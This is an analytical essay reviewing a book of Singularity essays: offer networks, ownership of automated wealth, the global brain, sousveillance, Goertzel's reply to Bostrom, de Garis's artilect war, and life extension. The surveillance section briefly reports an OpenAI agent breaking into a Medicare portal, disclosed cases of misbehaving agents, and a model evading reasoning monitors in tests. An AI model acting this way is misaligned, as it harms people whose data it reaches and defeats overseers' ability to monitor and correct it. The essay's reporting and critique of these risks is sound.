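| Person | Wants | Offers in return | Rule in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | plumbing | lessons | plumbing → lessons |
| Plumber | a website | plumbing | website → plumbing |
| Web designer | lessons | a website | lessons → website |

No two of them can trade directly. The plumber could fix the teacher's sink but doesn't want lessons, and the other two pairs fail in the same way. The software instead treats each person as a rule: "if I receive this, I will give that". Starting from plumbing, it finds a closed loop in which the plumber fixes the teacher's sink, the teacher gives the designer lessons, and the designer builds the plumber's website. Matching in an offer network means searching a huge collection of such rules for closed loops. More members make more loops possible but also make the search harder.

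The example leaves out quantity. A website may be worth thirty lessons, and the designer may want only five. A designer paid in money could buy five lessons and spend the rest of the fee elsewhere. Heylighen concedes that exact matches will be very hard to find without money. The software would also need a precise common vocabulary for everything anyone might offer or want.

He would add slack by borrowing from gift economies. Some people would make offers without asking for anything in return, and a reputation system would record who contributed, so that people who habitually took without giving would find fewer others willing to help them. Waste would also count as an unconditional offer, and the software would search for someone who could use it, as makers of cooking oil use grape seeds left over from winemaking.

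Offer networks drew sharp questions before the book appeared. Monson (2014), in *Beyond Money ?*, forwarded an email exchange in which Shann Turnbull, who worked on alternative currencies, called them a variation on Local Exchange Trading Schemes. These are local clubs, already running in hundreds of places, whose members trade services for credits. Turnbull also cited a Bank of England paper on electronic barter. According to that paper, money arose because it reduces the information people need, and it would survive for the same reason even if computers made barter much cheaper.

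Offer networks do differ from local exchange schemes, which still keep accounts in a unit of credit, a small currency. Goertzel wanted no unit at all. Heylighen gives a reason for doing without one: communities that invent their own currencies end up with incompatible systems, and attempts to connect them tend to fail because they become too complex. This answers the charge that the idea is old, but not the argument about information, which is that a plumber can learn from a price that websites have become more expensive without having to know why.

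David Weinbaum, a contributor to the book, raised the problem of scale in the same exchange. He asked how an offer network could coordinate chip manufacture, motorway construction or the search for an Ebola vaccine, where thousands of people must cooperate for years under uncertainty. He suggested using simpler measures of value for more complex projects, but admitted that this was "no more than hand waving". Taken far enough, his suggestion would reduce value to a single number, as a price does.

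A few days before these objections, Goertzel had sketched two ways to do the matching, though he said he hadn't thought about the algorithm in detail. In one, a program would evolve plans for who does what. A plan would score zero if it required anyone to do something they were unwilling to do. Otherwise, its score would be the sum of the values that members placed on their parts in it. In the other, which he preferred, simulated members would trade with one another repeatedly, and the network would recommend the best result. Both methods need a way to add one person's satisfaction to another's, so the software would still need a common scale of value.

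Goertzel also wanted to run simulations as a "stupidity test" of the whole idea, though he thought simulating a realistic population was infeasible because nobody had the data. Simulations were still part of the plan four years later. SingularityNET's *Offer Network* (2018) describes the concept as "still very much in development" and connects it with SingularityNET, Goertzel's online marketplace for AI services. By then the members could be AI programs as well as people, and the exchanges had become "not-only-monetary", a considerable retreat from an economy beyond money. The retreat was sensible because programs that trade data and computing time can describe their offers exactly, unlike people looking for a good pianist.

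Heylighen expected a working global network to take several decades, but he also expected automation and cheap energy to make most goods nearly free within "a couple of decades". If both forecasts are right, people will have less need for the network by the time it arrives, because most goods will already be nearly free. The computer scientist Hibbard (2012) had already disputed the premise of abundance in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, a reply to an earlier article by Goertzel. He argued that some things, starting with intelligent matter itself, would keep their economic value even after the Singularity.

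Chris Odom, who wrote the chapter on a decentralized system for financial and legal transactions, was working on tools for more immediate use. He created Open-Transactions, free software for issuing digital cash, cheques and other financial instruments. Bitcoin Wiki's *Open Transactions* lists untraceable payments and instant settlement among its advantages over Bitcoin, but calls it "a centralized transaction system". Euromoney's *Meet Monetas, the latest in Bitcoin-inspired payment platforms* describes Monetas, which Odom co-founded in 2012, as the project's commercial form. According to Open-Transactions, he left Monetas in March 2015, four months before the book came out, and co-founded another firm, Stash. Monetas then worked only on its own commercial version of the software. By November 2022 Odom was promoting a wallet for use across many blockchains. The white paper *MatterFI* (Odom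 and Pospieszalski, 2022) describes the wallet.

### Who would own the gains

In their call for chapters, Ted and Ben Goertzel asked whether advanced technology would go to the few or the many. Hanson argued that once machines do most of the work, the income will go to whoever owns the machines, the land and the businesses that supply them. He expected these owners' wealth to grow about as fast as the economy, so that even a small part of it could keep every human in comfort.

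That holds for people who own something, but a worker with no savings or pension has nothing to multiply, however fast the economy doubles, and would depend on taxes or charity. Heylighen takes this problem more seriously. He discusses taxing capital and pollution to pay for a basic income, but worries that people would spend some of the money on drugs or guns. He prefers a "universal basic offer" of food, shelter, medical care and education, which the state would at first buy with tax money and the better-off would later supply as community service. Ideally they would volunteer, for the sake of their reputations. This is an odd result for a scheme of free exchange, since someone would have to decide which goods count as basic, and poor people would lose the freedom to choose differently that cash gives them.

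Ownership might not be secure either. Econlib points out that humans in Hanson's world would hold most of the wealth while contributing nothing, surrounded by far more numerous ems that live through years in a single day. Even at one year a day, 365 generations of ems would pass in each human generation. If each em generation had a 1 per cent chance of turning on the human owners, the chance of a revolt within one human generation would be about 97 per cent. Hanson had argued in 2008 that wars break out between separate peoples, and that robots who traded with humans and worked beside them would have little reason to attack. Econlib replies that ems would become a separate people within a few of their own generations. On that view, a retired human living off investments would be safe for only a few months.

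## Society before the Singularity: distributed intelligence, surveillance, conflict and longer lives

Hanson's ems would be separate minds, each copied from one person. Heylighen (2013), by contrast, argued in *Return to Eden*, a preprint of his chapter, that superhuman intelligence would be spread across all people and machines on the Internet rather than contained in a single AI system. Together, these people and machines would form the global brain, which would tackle whatever problems humanity faced.

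### One brain or many worldviews

Heylighen describes the global brain with four attributes that believers usually reserve for God. HuffPost (2014) lists the technologies he expected to produce each one.

| Attribute | Heylighen's practical meaning | Technologies and trends behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | knowing everything needed to solve our problems | AI, online courses, web pages whose meaning software can interpret |
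| Omnipresence | being available anywhere at any time | connected objects, wearable computers, cloud computing |
| Omnipotence | providing any product or service at negligible cost | robots, 3D printing, connected objects |
| Omnibenevolence | aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number | education, abundance, more contact between people |

The first two have come furthest. More than a billion people now use AI, and anyone with a phone and a signal can ask it a question. The fourth has the weakest support. HuffPost concedes that it is the hardest to justify with mechanisms and relies instead on a correlation: better-educated people who know more about other cultures tend to be less violent. But the global brain would also contain software that companies own and train, and how education affects people is a poor guide to how that software would behave.

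The use of AI has spread much as Heylighen expected, but control of it remains concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models and hold back stronger ones. The best models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. AI agents work in large teams, which looks like distributed intelligence, but one company can run a whole team on copies of one model and can change or withdraw that model for everyone at once.

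Heylighen could reply that these models learned from text written by millions of people and still depend on people for their goals. Both points are true, but they make his claim much weaker, since almost any modern technology draws on the knowledge of millions. His forecast about the form a superintelligence would take can't be judged yet, because nobody has built one. The speaker in *Dialogue 11.1* who feared that a single system would dominate first hasn't been proved right either, because several rival companies remain close together in the lead.

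Veitas and Weinbaum also expected many minds, but put more weight on the differences between them. In their "World of Views", people, machines and organisations each live by a worldview, which combines facts about the world, personal experience and beliefs shared by a group. Worldviews would be modular, so someone could replace one cluster of beliefs and keep the rest. They would also be open, so even rivals could deal with one another. Temporary coalitions would replace nation states, much as volunteers come together to work on an open-source program and leave when it is finished.

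Veitas and Weinbaum begin with a feedback loop. Technology helps people model their surroundings, better models let them change those surroundings, and they then need better models to understand the changes. Farming, for example, led to larger settlements, where people had to solve problems of storage, waste and trade among strangers. Veitas and Weinbaum think change has now outrun people's ability to model it, so governments and markets act on unreliable models. Trying to protect every weak point can make matters worse. They compare this to favouring an injured limb long after it has healed, until the limb loses its normal range of movement. They think a society with many independent worldviews can adapt better.

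Veitas and Weinbaum make a sensible case for variety, but it depends on the doubtful premise that "the specific characteristics of future agents do not matter" because interactions shape a society far more. That may hold among rough equals, but if one agent could outthink all the others, its characteristics would matter a great deal. Veitas and Weinbaum also argue that the world they describe will probably follow once society has reached abundance and avoided the existential risks of rapid change, so their argument doesn't help in judging those risks. In 2026, a thousand agents running on one model add little variety, because they have nearly the same worldview.

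Heylighen named four main dangers: failures that cascade through a closely connected world, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a conservative backlash against rapid change.

Cascades have happened. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The evidence on manipulation is more mixed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Heylighen gave no date or scale for any of the four dangers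 and wrote that nobody could predict their precise impact, so later events were likely to confirm some of what he wrote.

### Surveillance and sousveillance

A network that holds all the information people need must also hold a lot of information about them. That information could be visible only to officials and companies or, under sousveillance, to the public as well.

Ben Goertzel, who wrote the book's chapter "Sousveillance and AGI" with Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, had earlier been unsure whether a strong form of sousveillance would be good or bad. In *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone* (2009), he hoped it would let people think and feel together in new ways, perhaps even producing a group mind with some awareness of itself. He also warned that in such a society "incomprehensible intelligence will be at a premium", since people too hard to understand would keep something like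 privacy even when others could see everything they did.

Darnella Frazier's phone video of George Floyd's killing in 2020 showed what ordinary people can do by watching the authorities in return. It contradicted the first police statement and became evidence at the officer's trial. But a phone camera is much less useful against a government that searches databases, and AI makes such searches cheaper.

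Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The case suggests that a supplier's objections are a weak safeguard against mass surveillance, though it does not prove that any agency used Claude for that purpose.

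AI companies also monitor their own systems, and outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. But *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

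Goertzel's remark about incomprehensible intelligence has turned out to apply to the machines. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest model was better at evading such monitors in some tests. Giving the public access to this written reasoning would help only as long as it accurately described what the model was doing.

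### Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

If outsiders can see so little, one remedy is to develop AI in the open, as Goertzel was trying to do with OpenCog. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in his widely read 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a long review with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) summarised Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel called this strain of thinking elitist. He found that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought it might be best for a small group to develop advanced AI in secret, expressed it more openly.

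As Goertzel restates Bostrom's argument, human-level AI would probably lead to superintelligence fairly soon, and superintelligence would probably be disastrous for humanity unless its makers met some very particular conditions. On this argument, even a 1 per cent chance that human-level AI is near would deserve careful attention. Goertzel accepted the first claim, and expected the gap between human-level AI and the Singularity to be well under the 16 years Kurzweil allowed. He also accepted that a superintelligence would differ from Einstein far more than Einstein differs from the village idiot.

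Goertzel rejected the second step for two reasons. First, he argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that terrible outcomes were possible, but talked as if they had shown them to be likely. Second, he said they assumed that an intelligent machine maximises a reward, and so might cover the universe with paperclips if someone gave it a foolish goal. He preferred the account of Weinbaum and Veitas, his contributors on the World of Views, in which intelligence organises itself and outgrows its earlier aims as it interacts with a changing world. On that account, the future looked uncertain, as it always had, but not especially doomed.

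The first complaint is logically fair, but it doesn't defeat the case for regulation. People insure their houses even when they think a fire is unlikely, and nobody can rebuild after extinction. The second complaint is less convincing now. Developers in 2026 still use reinforcement learning to shape their models, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, so the approach that Goertzel considered dangerous is the one in use. A mind that outgrows its aims isn't obviously safer, since it could also outgrow its concern for people.

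A further problem with openness is that a company cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to deal with this before release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November. Anyone can now inspect them, as an advocate of openness would want, or try to train the missing skills back in.

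### De Garis's road to war

In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper, Hugo de Garis forecast a war over whether to build artilects, his word for machines with godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next step in evolution, while "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists for fear that artilects would treat humans as pests. "Cyborgs" would hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.

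The trouble would start with household robots and other products that grew cleverer each year. As the gap between robots and people narrowed, political parties would form around the three positions. People would panic, and some would assassinate company heads and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans would know they had to act before artilects existed, because afterwards they would certainly lose. They would seize control of a world government, which de Garis thought likely to exist by mid-century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists, able to follow the same reasoning, would already have armed themselves. The war would come late in the century and kill billions.

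He supports the figure with a graph of deaths in major wars. Wars killed about 1 million people in Napoleon's time, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. The toll rose 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and the same rise again would give 2.5 to 10 billion deaths by about 2075. The upper figure is close to the entire population that demographers expect by then. Three data points are a weak basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The graph also covers major wars in general, so it isn't evidence that one will be fought over AI.

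His comparison of minds has a similar weakness. He puts the brain at 10^16 operations a second (10^11 neurons, 10^4 connections each, 10 signals a second) and a handheld artilect at 10^40, a trillion trillion times as many. Yet he also says that the supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's speed but "far from being intelligent by human standards", so by his own account speed isn't enough for intelligence.

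The war de Garis forecast is not yet due, but one of his earlier dates has passed. He expected engineers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, which would let a handheld device hold a trillion trillion bits. A phone with a terabyte of storage holds about 8 trillion, so his forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100 billion. He did better on politics, where he expected the debate to spread from technical specialists to the general public, though he gave no date for this step, which made the forecast hard to get wrong. By 2015 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had both publicly warned about superhuman AI, as Goertzel noted in his reply to Bostrom.

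By late 2026 AI companies faced plenty of political opposition, but it did not divide people as de Garis had expected. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (November 2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reports that its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so people resembling both Terrans and Cosmists signed the same text. The organisers also objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. By that description, the company combined the positions of both camps. De Garis had said the same of himself in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, where he called himself both a Cosmist and a Terran.

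In de Garis's next stage, a general panic leads to assassination and sabotage. Petitions, lawsuits and bans on AI in schools are ordinary politics and don't meet that description, and neither does an isolated threat or attack. No organised campaign of such violence was under way by December 2026. His best evidence for a bitter split was that audiences at his talks voted roughly half for building artilects and half against. But he also noticed that most of them were "highly ambivalent", which makes them less likely to fight over the question.

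### Longer lives and fewer births

Max More titled his chapter "Longer Lives on the Brink of Global Population Contraction: A Report from 2040". In *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation*, an essay he first wrote in 1996 and later revised, More had already cited a United Nations projection that world population would peak around 2040, at about 9.3 billion, and then fall. He wrote the essay to answer people who opposed life extension because they feared overcrowding.

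More mainly argues that population growth depends on how many children people have and hardly at all on how long they live afterwards. If women had 1.5 children each, 100 people would have 75 children, and each later generation would also be three-quarters the size of the one before. Even if nobody ever died, the total would never exceed 400. With three children per woman, each generation would be 50% larger than the one before, and the population would keep growing however early people died after raising their families.

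More returned to the subject in a later essay, *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, where he describes a study by the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova, who modelled Sweden's population from 2005 to 2105. Without life extension, it fell by a third, from 9 million to about 6 million. If everyone stopped ageing at 60, it rose by 22 per cent, to about 11 million. More emphasises how small that rise is over a century. But Sweden would still have over 80 per cent more people than it would without life extension, many of them very old by today's standards.

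The projected peak has moved further away since More's first essay.

| Projection, as More reports it | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, cited in his earlier essay | about 2040, 9.3 billion | not given |
| UN, 2022 | 2080s, 10.4 billion | 10.35 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre, medium scenario | 2070 to 2080, 9.8 billion | 9.5 billion |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation | 2064, 9.7 billion | 8.8 billion |

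In its 2024 revision, the UN barely changed its 2022 figures, projecting a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. If the world's population were about to shrink in 2040, the peak would come more than two decades before the earliest of the recent projections, but nobody can rule that out. By 2022 two-thirds of people lived in places where women had fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep a population steady, and in South Korea the average had fallen to 0.72 by 2023. Most of the uncertainty concerns Africa, whose population would almost triple by 2100 in the UN's projection but only double in the Institute's.

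Max More worries about too few workers rather than too many people. He thinks that longer healthy lives would keep people working and that AGI might fill some of the remaining gaps. Curing diseases one at a time would extend life less than most people expect. By his figures, curing cancer would add only about 3.5 years to life expectancy, and ending cancer, diabetes and all cardiovascular disease would raise it only to about 90, because people saved from one disease of old age soon die of another.

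### The Methuselarity

Aubrey de Grey wants to treat ageing itself, by repairing the damage that builds up in the body. He expects the treatments to arrive piecemeal. The first might give a 60-year-old an extra 20 or 30 years, during which researchers could learn to repair the kinds of damage they missed. De Grey's "Methuselarity" is the point after which medicine stays ahead of ageing in this way, so that people's risk of dying from age-related causes no longer rises as they get older.

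In the 2009 paper that shares its title with his chapter, he compared the Methuselarity with the Singularity. Both are thresholds in technological progress. The Singularity is supposed to bring ever faster progress, but after the Methuselarity, medical progress could slow and still hold off ageing, because the most common kinds of damage would already be under control and the rest would take longer to become dangerous.

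De Grey's claim can be tested against death rates. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so to keep a person's risk constant from age 80 to 88, medicine would have to halve the death rate at each age over those eight years, a fall of about 8 per cent a year. In rich countries, death rates among old people have fallen by something like 1 or 2 per cent a year in recent decades. A few years of 8 per cent falls wouldn't confirm the claim, since a single new drug could cause them and then bring no further improvement. Confirming it would require following one generation of old people for decades and finding that their risk of death stayed constant.
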